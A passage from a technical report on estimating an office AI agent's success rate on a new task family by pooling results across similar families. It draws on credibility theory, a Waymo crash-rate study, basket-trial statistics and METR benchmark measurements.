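| From new tasks | 0.81 / 2.2 | 0.74 / 4.7 | 0.79 / 7.5 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 / 3.7 | 0.48 / 11.4 | 0.69 / 12.1 |

All three methods do worse on unfamiliar work, but the drop is smallest for the demand ratings. Text embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, which is a strong reason not to rely on wording to decide which office tasks are alike.

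For single models, better ranking did not mean better calibration. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings ranked questions better for GPT-4o (0.83) than for o1 (0.71), but their calibration error was higher for GPT-4o (5.8 points) than for o1 (1.5 points).

An average error of 3.7 points is small for many purposes, but not for an agent that has to be right almost every time. If a predicted success rate of 95% were really 91.3%, the company would get almost 9 wrong forms in every 100 instead of the 5 it expected. The average also covers both high and low predictions, so the error near 95% could be larger or smaller.

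Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in prediction quality on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their data. Their 63 tasks cover only some combinations of demands, and few of the questions are hard enough that the best models fail them. The team expects wider coverage to make predictions as good for new tasks as for familiar ones, but nobody has yet shown this. The 15 models are also old, and they were answering questions, not acting through tools.

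They also object that the difficulty scores in item response theory depend on which systems someone happened to test and soon go out of date. Their own ratings describe the task alone, so a customs form keeps the same ratings when the model changes, which would suit the company well. But the company still has to learn how the ratings relate to success from its own agent's record, which has only 47 failures across the five established families. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten failures per feature, so the company could use perhaps four features and certainly not 19. It should pick them in advance, for instance the number of pages to read and the number of facts to extract.

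### Making similar families' rates correlated

The second method keeps the family as the unit and needs less data, but someone has to judge which families are alike. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Doyeon Jang applies it to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. An insurer has Waymo's crash records from a few cities and needs to price liability coverage for the next one.

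Jang describes each city c by a list of numbers, φ(c), and measures the similarity of two cities with a function called a kernel:

S(c, c′) = exp(−‖φ(c) − φ(c′)‖² / 2ℓ²).

The double bars mean the distance between the two lists. Cities with identical lists have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls, and Jang chose ℓ so that half of the pairs of cities have a similarity above 0.5.

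Let α be the amount by which a city's crash rate (on a log scale) differs from what the rest of the model predicts. An exchangeable model draws each α independently. Jang's model draws them together, with the similarity as the correlation, so that if one city turns out to be dangerous, the forecasts for similar cities rise too. For a new city, let **s** be the list of its similarities to the known cities, **S** the table of their similarities to each other and σ² the variance of α. The forecast for the new city's α is then normal, with

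mean = **s**ᵀ**S**⁻¹α

variance = σ²(1 − **s**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**s**).

With only one known city, this reduces to a mean of s × α and a variance of σ²(1 − s²). A new city with a similarity of 0.9 takes on 90% of the known city's difference, and its variance drops to 19% of σ². At a similarity of 0.1, the known city hardly affects the forecast. When there are several known cities, the matrix **S**⁻¹ stops two near-identical ones from counting twice.

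The company can get its similarities from the four facts it used to draw its family boundaries. A simple rule is to start at 1 and halve the similarity for each fact on which two families differ. (This is Jang's kernel with each fact coded as zeros and ones.)

| Task family | Main tool | Usual failure | Errors surface | Cost of an error | Similarity to customs forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs forms | Document reader | Misreading | Within days | High | 1 |
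| Contract extraction | Document reader | Misreading | After months | High | 0.5 |
| Invoice matching | Document reader | Misreading | At once | Low | 0.25 |
| Refunds | Customer database | Wrong record | Within days | Low | 0.125 |
| Supplier emails | Email | Wrong message | Within days | Low | 0.125 |
| Address changes | Customer database | Wrong record | At once | Low | 0.06 |

The success rate for contract extraction is 9.6 points below the pool mean of 89.6%. Used alone, it would lower the forecast for customs forms by half that gap, to 84.8%. The rate for address changes is 8.4 points above the mean, but used alone it would raise the forecast by only half a point. If we use all five families and treat their observed rates as exact, the forecast before any customs forms is 85.2%, and its variance is 28% smaller than B. Adding the 12 successes raises the estimate to 88.6%, with a 5% lower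 bound of about 81%. The exchangeable version gave an estimate of 93.3% and a lower bound of 85%.

So a plausible view of which tasks are alike lowers the agent's estimate by nearly five points, a bigger change than halving or doubling K made. The halving rule is also arbitrary. If each difference cut the similarity to a quarter, the estimate would be 91.3%. Learning the similarities from data would be better, as Jang tried to do.

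### Waymo's crashes in four cities

Jang's data are 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026. The reports don't include mileage, so Jang estimated it at about 116 million miles from Waymo's published totals.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
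| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The weights come from the ordinary Bühlmann–Straub formula, with a K of about 56 million miles. They are surprisingly low for cities with so many crashes. If crashes in each city had arrived at random at a constant rate, the same formula would give every city a weight of about 0.9 or more. But Jang measured the noise from how much the rate varied within a city between software versions and quarters, and it varied a lot. Similarly, if the success rate of the company's agent on invoices kept changing, two hundred runs would deserve less weight than the formula gave them.

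To learn the similarities, Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small areas and collected data on their roads, population, land use and past crashes by human drivers. Jang then trained a neural network to represent each area as 32 numbers, with similar numbers for areas where human drivers crash at similar rates. Phoenix and Austin were the most similar pair among the four Waymo cities, with a similarity of 0.91, but they have the lowest and highest Waymo crash rates in the table.

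Jang then left out each city in turn, predicted its crashes from the other three, and took the logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to the actual number. Totals closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Model | Total score over four cities |
|---|---|
| One merged rate | −133.2 |
| Partial pooling, cities exchangeable | −28.2 |
| Partial pooling, similarity from human crash rates | −29.6 |
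| Partial pooling, learned similarity | −30.2 |
| Partial pooling, similarity from raw road and weather data | −30.2 |

The merged rate did worst against the partial pooling models on Phoenix. The other three cities together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes, but it had 134. The partial pooling models had no better information about Phoenix, but they allowed for differences between cities, so their forecasts were wide enough to include a number like 134. According to Jang's abstract, partial pooling beat "no pooling", but the model it beat was complete pooling. A model with no pooling couldn't make a forecast for a city it had no data from.

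Learned similarity had a slightly worse total than treating the cities as exchangeable, and it did worst on Austin, where it would have relied on Phoenix. Jang warns against reading much into the ranking of the four partial pooling models, because the ranking changed when the software reran the calculation with different random numbers.

### Why more crashes would not settle it

Four cities may be too few to show whether similarity helps. Jang checked this by simulating crash data for which the learned similarities were correct by construction. Even then, with about 648 crashes in four cities, learned similarity failed to beat exchangeable pooling about a quarter of the time. More crashes per city wouldn't have fixed this, because the results varied by chance mainly with which four cities were in the data.

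In a second simulation, Jang kept 40 crashes per city and added invented cities. With about twelve cities, learned similarity beat the version based on raw road and weather data 80% of the time. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the learned similarities are right, and the pairing of Phoenix with Austin suggests they may not be.

Jang's forecasts for cities where Waymo had little or no record contain a separate mistake that the company could easily make. The formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version behind about 99% of the crash records. As a result, the forecasts are 0.7 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, although no city in the data was below 2.9. Including the effect would give roughly 4 to 7, in line with the other cities. If the company's model has a term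 for the agent's version, a forecast for a new family has to include the effect of the version that will do the work.

### From cars to agents

The same mathematics applies here, and so does the lesson about the number of groups. With only five established families, the company can't tell from its own results whether its similarities are any good. The figure of twelve depends on how alike Jang's cities are and how much their crash rates differ, so it isn't a target for the company.

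Other parts of the study carry over less well. A Waymo car does the same job in every city, while an agent may use quite different tools for emails and contracts, so families of office tasks could easily differ more than cities do. Jang could draw on public maps and years of crashes by human drivers. The nearest equivalent for a trading company would be its clerks' error rates, but tasks that are hard for clerks needn't be hard for an agent. Finally, a graded customs form is a more direct measure of what the company cares about than Jang's crash count, which included all reported crashes regardless of fault, about ten times as many as lead to insurance claims.

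For now, the company should keep the exchangeable estimate of 93.3% and also report the 88.6% estimate, which assumes that customs forms are much like contracts. If the two would lead to different decisions, collecting results on more customs forms will settle the choice sooner than improving the kernel. After 50 forms without a failure, the two estimates would be about 97% and 93%.

### Combining machine grades with a few human ones

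Grading more customs forms takes more of the clerks' time, which is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) describes a way to use cheap machine grades without assuming they are correct. The paper also includes a simpler way to borrow more from similar task families.

Suppose the agent fills in 200 customs forms that clerks filed last year, and a program passes 190 of them, or 95%. A clerk then grades 30 of the 200, drawn at random, and passes 28 (93.3%). The program had passed 29 of those 30 (96.7%). The corrected estimate is

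human rate on the sample + λ × (machine rate on all forms − machine rate on the sample).

With λ = 1, this gives 93.3% + (95% − 96.7%) = 91.7%. The machine grades show that the clerk's 30 forms were slightly easier than the rest, and the formula adjusts for that. The program can be too lenient or too strict without biasing the result, because its errors appear in both machine rates and cancel on average. λ depends on how closely machine and human grades agree across all families. If they are unrelated, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human grades.

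The second step pools the corrected rates. Each family's own rate gets a weight of σ²/(σ² + d), where σ² is the variance between families and d is the sampling variance of the family's corrected rate. This is the credibility weight Z in another form. Good machine grading makes d smaller, so the family's estimate borrows less from the pool. The machine's average for a family can also serve as the value that the family's rate shrinks towards.

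Another version arranges the families in a hierarchy and gives each branch its own effect. The company could put invoices, contracts and customs forms in a branch for reading documents. A poor record on contracts would then lower the estimates for the whole branch, including customs forms, but would affect the estimate for address changes much less. The data determine how much each level matters, and nobody has to choose a similarity for every pair of families.

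Kawano and colleagues tested this on the language model phi-4, using 34 types of question from five benchmarks and grading a random 10% of the 9,324 questions. In place of machine grades, they used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. Estimated success rates were typically off by 8.2 percentage points using the graded questions alone and by 7.4 after the correction. Pooling reduced the error to 6.1 points, and the hierarchy reduced it to 5.9. Pooling without this extra information barely improved on the graded questions alone. When they used a weak earlier model's answers as the machine grades and fixed λ at 1, the error rose to 10.6 points, so λ is worth estimating.

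Their other test used 68,371 human ratings of chatbot answers, on a scale of 1 to 100, in 63 groups. A language model acted as the machine grader. Using only its grades, the hierarchy reduced the typical error from 2.3 to 1.9 points. When details of each conversation, such as answer length, were added, plain pooling had an error of 1.5 points and the hierarchy 1.7. This fits Jang's result. Once a model has good information about each group, knowing which groups are alike may add nothing.

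Kawano and colleagues insist that the human-graded runs be a random sample. In a simulation where reviewers were about twice as likely to grade answers that users had rejected, the estimates stayed biased no matter how many answers the reviewers graded. The estimates would also be biased if a clerk graded only the forms that looked suspicious.

The method treats d as known and calculates it from the graded runs, which is a weakness given the company's present record. For 12 successes out of 12 with no machine grades, d is zero, like the usual margin of error, so the estimate stays at 100%. Kawano and colleagues had about 27 graded questions per type on average and acknowledge that the approximation is weakest for the smallest groups. Until the company has a few dozen graded forms, including some failures, it should keep to the Beta or log-odds models, which count successes and failures directly.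 The method can still forecast for a family with no graded runs, using machine grades and the hierarchy, but Kawano and colleagues say it is an open question when such a forecast is reliable.

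## What goes wrong when task families are misdefined

All the estimates so far depend on how the company defined its six task families. If a family is badly defined, the formulas still produce a success rate and a lower bound, and nothing in the output looks wrong. This can happen when a family mixes easy and hard tasks, when that mix changes, when a new family is unlike those in the pool, or when one family is split into several near-copies.

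### Two kinds of task in one family

Suppose the agent gets 99% of routine customs forms right but only 60% of forms for hazardous goods, which need extra declarations. One form in ten is for hazardous goods, so the family's success rate is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%.

The average is correct, but no form has a 95% chance of success. In a typical batch of 100 forms, the agent makes about five mistakes, four of them on the ten hazardous-goods forms, where a mistake probably does the most harm.

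A sample of 12 forms can easily miss the problem. There is a 28% chance (0.9^12) that it contains no hazardous goods, in which case it is evidence about routine forms only. The agent has a 55% chance of getting all 12 right, and if it does, the chance that the sample contains no hazardous goods rises to 46%, because routine forms are easier to get right. The company can check by looking through the 12 forms, but only if someone there already suspects that hazardous goods are different.

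The company can't tell from the total number of failures that the family mixes two kinds of form either. If forms arrive in random order, the results follow exactly the same pattern as they would if every form had a 95.1% chance of success. After 200 forms, the company would have a fairly precise estimate of 95%. To detect the problem, it has to look at which forms failed. It should expect about ten failures in 200 forms, eight of them on the 20 or so hazardous-goods forms. If hazardous-goods forms arrive in batches, the success rate will also vary more from week to week than chance would explain.

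Tasks of similar length are a poor task family because they can mix tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails, even though length predicts success quite well on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current measurements, gives an example. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

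The company can record the agent's confidence, but it shouldn't rely on it to find a hidden group of forms that the agent is likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and measured how well the ratings separated successes from failures. Recent models have generally become better at this on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, but they have not noticeably improved on GAIA, where some of the newest are worse.

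A larger random sample is safer. It takes 29 forms to have a 95% chance of including at least one for hazardous goods, and 74 to have the same chance of including one that is also wrong, because those make up only 4% of all forms. A METR researcher applied similar reasoning to benchmarks in a January 2026 note. Measuring the length of task at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. With less diverse tasks, the sample could miss the type of task that the agent fails on in use.

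### When the mix changes

The company then signs a contract with a chemicals supplier, and hazardous goods rise from 10% to 40% of its customs forms. The overall success rate becomes

0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 60% = 83.4%.

The agent is as accurate as before on both kinds of form, but it now makes about 17 mistakes per 100 forms instead of 5. A manager who sees only the total may blame the latest model update and reverse it, which wouldn't change the error rate.

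If the overall rate changes while the rate for each kind of form stays the same, the mix of forms has changed. The company can see this only if its log records what kind each form is. With separate rates, it could have calculated the 83% on the day it signed the contract.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a decline in reliability. Suppose a new version of the agent gets 97% of routine forms right instead of 99%, and 50% of hazardous-goods forms instead of 60%. If hazardous-goods forms fall from 10% to 2% of the total in the same month, the overall success rate rises from 95.1% to 96.1%, even though the agent got worse at both kinds of form. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

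Giving the agent more freedom can change the mix of tasks it receives. For example, clerks who used to handle the awkward forms themselves may start passing them to the agent.

### A new family that doesn't belong with the pool

Now suppose that the agent's first 12 customs forms had gone badly, with 7 successes, and that its true success rate on them is 60%. This could happen if all 12 were for hazardous goods. The company's formula, with a K of 21.4 and a pool mean of 89.6%, gives

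0.359 × 58.3% + 0.641 × 89.6% = 78.4%.

The agent's own record is close to the true rate, but the pool pulls the estimate 18 points above it. The 5% lower bound, about 66%, is also too high. Under the model, the probability that the true rate is 60% or lower is only about 1%.

The error shrinks slowly as the agent completes more forms. If the agent's true success rate is 60%, the average estimate takes about 105 forms to come within five percentage points of that rate, and by then the agent will have made about 42 mistakes.

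The estimate is too high partly because the company estimated K from the five established families, which are fairly alike. If it includes the poor customs record when it estimates the spread and the mean, K drops to about 7.5 and the estimate drops to 68%, which is better but still eight points too high. A hierarchical model makes this kind of adjustment automatically.

If a result was very unlikely given the pool, the company should doubt that the new family resembles the others. Before the first form, the pool predicted about 10.8 successes in 12, with only a 2% chance of 7 or fewer. But a family can be a bad fit without producing such a clear signal. If the true rate were 75%, the agent would score 7 or lower only about 16% of the time, and its record would usually look like mild bad luck.

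### The same error in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have studied this problem closely because it arises in basket trials, which test one drug on several small groups, or baskets, of patients who have different cancers but share a genetic mutation. A rare cancer may supply only seven or eight patients, so researchers use results from the other baskets to inform the estimate for that one. Their hierarchical model is much the same as the company's.

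Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients each. They treated a drug as useless in a basket if 15% of patients responded to it, and as effective if 45% did. They set each statistical method's standard of proof so that a drug that was useless in all five baskets had a 10% chance of wrongly passing in each one. They then made the drug effective in some baskets and counted how often it wrongly passed in the others.

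When the drug worked in one basket, the hierarchical model wrongly passed the others 16.9% of the time instead of 10%. When it worked in two, three or four baskets, the error rate was between 21.6% and 42.1%. The good baskets raised the estimates for the bad ones. The company's situation is closest to the case of four good baskets and one bad one, because the agent does well in several families and the company is deciding about one where it may not. Analysing each basket separately avoids this inflation, because results in other baskets can't affect a basket's estimate.

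They also reanalysed a real trial of the drug vemurafenib. The table shows the two baskets with the lowest response rates.

| Cancer | Responded / patients | Separate estimate | Hierarchical estimate | Probability of beating 15%: separate / hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 0 / 10 | 0.9% | 9.7% | 1% / 26% |
| Bile duct | 1 / 8 | 12.6% | 17.0% | 33% / 52% |

Pooling moved the bile duct estimate from below the 15% line to above it with no additional patients. The table shows how much of the apparent evidence for a small group can come from other groups. Nobody knows the true response rates, so we can't tell from the table which estimates were closer.

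Pooling can also make a real effect harder to detect. In another set of simulations, the drug worked only in the smallest basket, which had seven patients. The hierarchical model detected this 63.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% to 70.2% for the other methods. A company that pools results across tasks could likewise take longer to notice that its agent is unusually good at one new kind of task.

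How well pooling works depends on whether the groups share a cause of success. Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, contrast vemurafenib with another drug, larotrectinib, which blocks the protein produced by a particular gene fusion that drives cancer regardless of the tissue. The larotrectinib trial pooled 55 patients with 12 types of cancer, of whom 75% responded, and regulators approved the drug across cancer types. The patients in the vemurafenib trial also shared a mutation, but the trial found preliminary signs of activity in only some of their cancers. In both trials, the shared mutation looked like a good reason to pool. Similarly, two task families may both begin with reading a document, yet the agent may fail at one of them for a reason unrelated to reading.

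Zhou and Ji add that the hierarchical model borrows too much from other groups when it underestimates the spread between them. The company has only five families, so this could happen to its estimates.

### One family counted four times

The company's results can also change without any new runs of the agent. Suppose a manager splits invoice matching by region into four families, each with 50 runs and the same 95% success rate. Invoice matching now makes up half of the pool's eight families.

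| | Five families | Invoice matching split into four |
|---|---|---|
| Pool mean | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| Between-family variance (B) | 0.0042 | 0.0027 |
| Credibility constant (K) | 21.4 | 27.9 |
| Estimate for 7 / 12 | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| Estimate for 12 / 12 | 93.3% | 94.1% |

The pool mean rises because invoice matching, a strong family, now counts four times. The between-family variance falls because four of the eight rates are identical, which makes the agent's work look more uniform than it is. The lower variance raises K, so the new family's own record counts for less. For an agent with 7 successes in 12, both changes raise an estimate that was already far too high.

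The figure of 27.9 slightly overstates the effect, because four real regions wouldn't all score exactly 95%. With ordinary chance variation between them, K would be about 24 and the estimate for 7 out of 12 would be about 80.5%, which is still a two-point rise caused by grouping the tasks differently.

Splitting a weak family would lower the pool mean instead. If the manager had divided contract extraction into four, the mean would have fallen to 86.0%. Whoever chooses how finely to split the old families can therefore push the estimate for a new one up or down. This can happen unintentionally, because a department that keeps detailed records will end up with more families than one that doesn't.

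The formula goes wrong because it treats every family as a separate draw from the population of possible families. Invoice matching in four regions is one draw, but the company has counted it four times. The four regions use the same tools, fail in the same way and would all break together if the document reader stopped working. An easy check is to merge any families that match on all four of the facts used to set the boundaries, then recalculate. If the estimate for customs forms changes noticeably, the original estimate depended on the number of labels.

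### Families too narrow to hold any evidence

Splitting families more finely helps protect against hidden mixtures, but a family that is too narrow has hardly any runs. Suppose the company sorts its 12 customs forms into six families by port and type of goods, with two forms in each. Each family's record then gets a weight of only 0.09. After two successes, each family's estimate is 90.5%, with a 5% lower bound of about 79%. Treating all the customs forms as a single family gives 93.3% and 85%.

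Estimates for these narrow families depend almost entirely on the pool, so a poor fit between a family and the pool is more dangerous. If the agent's true success rate in one of these families were 60%, the estimate after two forms would average about 87%. The manager who split the families to get a more specific answer would mostly get back the pool's average.

Testing each narrow family separately requires many runs. The company needs 29 forms without a failure to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to 10%, so it needs 174 for six families. To get 29 hazardous-goods forms to test, it would have to wait for about 290 customs forms to arrive.

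A split is worth this drawback when the agent's success rate or the consequences of a mistake are likely to differ a lot between the two parts. Splitting off hazardous goods is easily justified, because the agent's success rate is 60% on them and 99% on other goods. Splitting two ports that use the same form probably isn't, unless one port's inspectors are much stricter.

### How much agents differ between kinds of work

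The invented gap between 99% and 60% is not extreme compared with published results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. On visual computer use, where the agent uses websites and desktop programs as a person would, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

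For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. Under that assumption, a horizon 40 times shorter is equivalent to a little over five doublings, so an agent that succeeded on 90% of software tasks of some length would succeed on only about 27% of equally long computer-use tasks. If the horizon were 100 times shorter, it would succeed on about 14%. If the trading company's five established families used programming interfaces and customs forms required clicking through a government website, the old record could have greatly overstated the agent's reliability on customs forms.

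The estimate is rough. OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, published only overall scores, and METR says the uncertainty about it is high. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so poor clicking may account for much of the gap. But METR points out that this might not explain the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena.

The gap is also out of date. METR's data ended in March 2025, when computer use was about two years behind the other domains but improving at a similar pace. By June 2026, according to a table from R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the same benchmark, and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a command line. Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but these don't suggest a fortyfold gap.

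A newer benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 much longer tasks. Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person at roughly 1.6 hours. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. Comparing such figures requires checking which score they use, because Epoch AI explains that the benchmark has two. One counts only tasks completed in full, and the other, more lenient, is the average share of checkpoints met, with about 27 checkpoints per task. A customs form with 26 of 27 fields correct would score very well on the lenient measure even though the customs office would reject it.

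So a deployer shouldn't plan with the figure of 40 to 100 today. The figure is more useful as evidence that such gaps can exist and can close within a year or so, which would make reliability estimates from an old pool too low for some kinds of work. METR still expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Task families can also differ in how reliably an agent behaves, as well as in how often it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Newer models scored moderately better than older ones on τ-bench but barely better on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's structured customer-service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended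 questions leave more ways to fail.

One model's results show the size of the change. The Princeton leaderboard's pages *Agent: GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these figures:

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

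GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 models on τ-bench, but its scores put it eighth in *Benchmark: GAIA*. Nearly all of the difference in overall reliability comes from consistency. A deployer who chose the model for its reliability in customer service would have been disappointed by its work on open-ended research. *Key Findings*, a summary on the same site, warns that reliability scores from a single benchmark can mislead.

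With only 26 airline tasks, the success rate on τ-bench could easily be off by eight points. The two benchmarks also used different scaffolds, so the model isn't the only thing that changed. The reliability score is not a success rate, so the company couldn't put these scores into its credibility formula. The model in fifth place on GAIA, for example, got only 25.7% of the answers right.

### Lower error on average, higher error for one family

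Pooled estimates are still usually more accurate on average. In a further simulation, Daniells and colleagues drew each basket's response rate at random, so that the drug was useless in about half of them. The hierarchical model was right about all five baskets in 63% of trials, compared with 58% for separate analyses. It also detected an effective drug more often, at 87.5% against 81.5%. But it declared a useless drug effective 5.0% of the time, more than twice the 2.25% rate of the separate analyses.

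The same thing happens with success rates. Suppose the company gives the agent ten new task families and has it attempt each one 12 times. The agent's true success rate is 90% on nine of them and 60% on the tenth. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error, in percentage points, of each kind of estimate when the company uses its usual pool.

| True success rate | Own record only | Pooled estimate |
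|---|---|---|
| 90% (nine families) | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| 60% (one family) | 14.1 | 19.6 |
| All ten together | 9.4 | 6.9 |

Pooling reduces the overall error by about a quarter. It improves nine estimates that were already good but worsens the one dangerous estimate. A company forecasting its total number of mistakes might accept that trade. But if the company is deciding whether to let the agent file customs forms alone, better estimates for the other nine families won't prevent a seized shipment.

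Mean squared error also penalizes a ten-point underestimate as much as a ten-point overestimate, although an unnecessary check costs the company far less than a wrong form that nobody checks.

There is also less reason to expect the family up for promotion to be typical. A company usually starts with the work that suits an agent best and then moves on to harder work, so the agent may well do worse on the next family than the pool suggests. A family that the agent handles somewhat poorly can then be promoted through ordinary luck. If the agent's true success rate on customs forms were 75%, it would have a 39% chance of getting at least 10 of the 12 right, and the company's formula would then estimate its success rate at 87% or more.

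## Testing the pooling and guarding against a family that does not fit

The company can use a held-out family test, in which it treats one of the old families as new, to check how well its pool predicts an unfamiliar family.

1. Remove all of one family's runs from the record.
2. Estimate the pool's mean and K again from the families that remain. Reusing the old K would let the removed family influence its own prediction.
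3. Predict the removed family's successes, giving a probability to every possible count.
4. Take the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the actual count.
5. Put the family back, repeat with the next one, and add up the scores.
6. Do the same for complete pooling and for no pooling, and compare the totals. As in Jang's test on cities, totals closer to zero are better.

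Without pooling, a family with no runs gives no basis for a forecast. A flat Beta(1, 1) prior can stand in for the missing forecast because it gives every count the same probability. The company's five established families then score as follows.

| Family removed | No pooling (flat prior) | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | −5.3 | −4.8 | −3.6 |
| Address changes | −5.0 | −9.2 | −5.1 |
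| Refunds | −4.6 | −2.4 | −3.1 |
| Supplier emails | −4.4 | −5.3 | −3.4 |
| Contract extraction | −4.1 | −7.9 | −4.1 |
| Total | −23.4 | −29.6 | −19.3 |

Partial pooling has the best total. Complete pooling does best on refunds, where the success rate is close to the merged rate of the other four families, but its narrow predictions do badly on the best and worst families. Partial pooling does no better than the flat prior on those two families. Its whole advantage over the flat prior comes from the three in the middle, so the total gives little reassurance about an unusual family.

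Five families are also too few to establish that partial pooling is better than the flat prior. It beats the flat prior by an average of 0.84 per family, but the 95% interval for that average runs from about −0.2 to 1.9. The interval is probably too narrow, because any two of the five predictions share three of their four families. In Jang's simulations, it took about twelve cities to distinguish a good measure of similarity from a poorer one most of the time.

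### Predicting the rest of a record

The company already has 12 results on customs forms, so the test would match its real problem more closely if it kept the first 12 runs of the removed family, combined them with the pool, and predicted the rest. This also allows a fair comparison with predictions based on the family's own record alone.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, put together the baseball data set for a test of this kind. For 15 of the 18 players, the partially pooled estimate was closer than the raw average to the player's result over the rest of the season. The figures in a textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, give a typical error of 0.065 for the raw averages, 0.037 for the merged average and 0.034 for partial pooling. Most of the gain came from using the pool at all, and choosing the right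 weight added little. The company's families differ more, relative to their noise, than these players did, so the weight should matter more for the company.

### METR's held-out families

In March 2026, METR ran a held-out family test on the statistical model behind its time horizons. The model has a curve for each AI system that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each curve has a time horizon and a slope, which sets how fast success falls. For every pairing of an AI system and a task family, METR refitted the model without that system's attempts at that family, then predicted the system's success rate on each of the family's tasks. It scored the predictions by squared error and log-probability.

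METR removed whole families because tasks within a family can be very similar, which would make the result on a single missing task easy to predict from the rest. The same would happen if the company predicted the result on one invoice from the other 199. The score would look excellent, but the company would learn nothing from it about customs forms.

METR compared about a dozen ways of drawing the curve, and the one that gave all AI systems the same slope predicted best on both scores. METR had first tried pulling each system's slope towards the average, and the harder it pulled, the better the predictions became. According to METR, estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than it is worth. Each system still kept its own time horizon, so the test favoured complete pooling only for the slope.

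Several other versions, including the standard one with separate slopes, scored almost as well, but they don't all give the same answer. The standard curve puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, while METR's figures imply about 8 hours with a shared slope. METR's suite has few tasks that long, so the held-out scores are little help in deciding which is right. Even with 80 families, this kind of test is weakest at the edge of the record, which is where a new kind of task is likely to be.

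### The spread of rates and other groupings

A simpler check is to simulate results from the model and see whether they look like the real ones. If the agent had the same 92% success rate in every family, the observed rates in five records of these lengths would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 7.3 points, and one that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand simulations. This rules out complete pooling far more firmly than the held-out test did.

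Partial pooling passes the same check automatically, because the company set K to match the observed spread. The company has to check it against something the fit didn't use, such as the lowest rate. In about 40% of simulations from the fitted pool, the weakest of five families has a rate of 80% or lower, so contract extraction's result is not surprising. If that had happened in only 1% of simulations, the company should have suspected that its families fall into separate clusters.

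The company should also redo the calculation with other reasonable groupings. It based its family boundaries partly on the main tool and on how soon errors surface, and grouping by either one alone would give fewer, broader families. The table compares these two groupings with the original families and with the version that split invoice matching by region.

| Grouping of the old families | Families | K | Estimate for 12/12 | 5% lower bound for 12/12 | Estimate for 7/12 |
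|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 21.4 | 93.3% | 85% | 78.4% |
| By main tool | 3 | 47.8 | 92.4% | 86% | 84.0% |
| By how soon errors surface | 3 | 18.6 | 92.7% | 84% | 76.4% |
| Invoice matching split into four | 8 | 27.9 | 94.1% | 87% | 81.6% |

The choice of grouping matters if it changes the decision. If the company wanted a lower bound of at least 80% for customs forms, every grouping would pass. If it wanted 85%, the original grouping would only just pass and one of the others would fail. The decision would then depend on the choice of grouping, so the company should collect more forms.

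Agreement between groupings doesn't show that customs forms belong with the old families, because every row of the table depends on the assumption that customs forms are another draw from the pool.

### A prior that lets a family leave the pool

The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, drops that assumption. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues proposed it in 2016 for early cancer trials. Each family has two possible sources for its success rate θ:

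with probability π, log-odds of θ ~ Normal(m, s)

with probability 1 − π, log-odds of θ ~ a wide distribution of the family's own.

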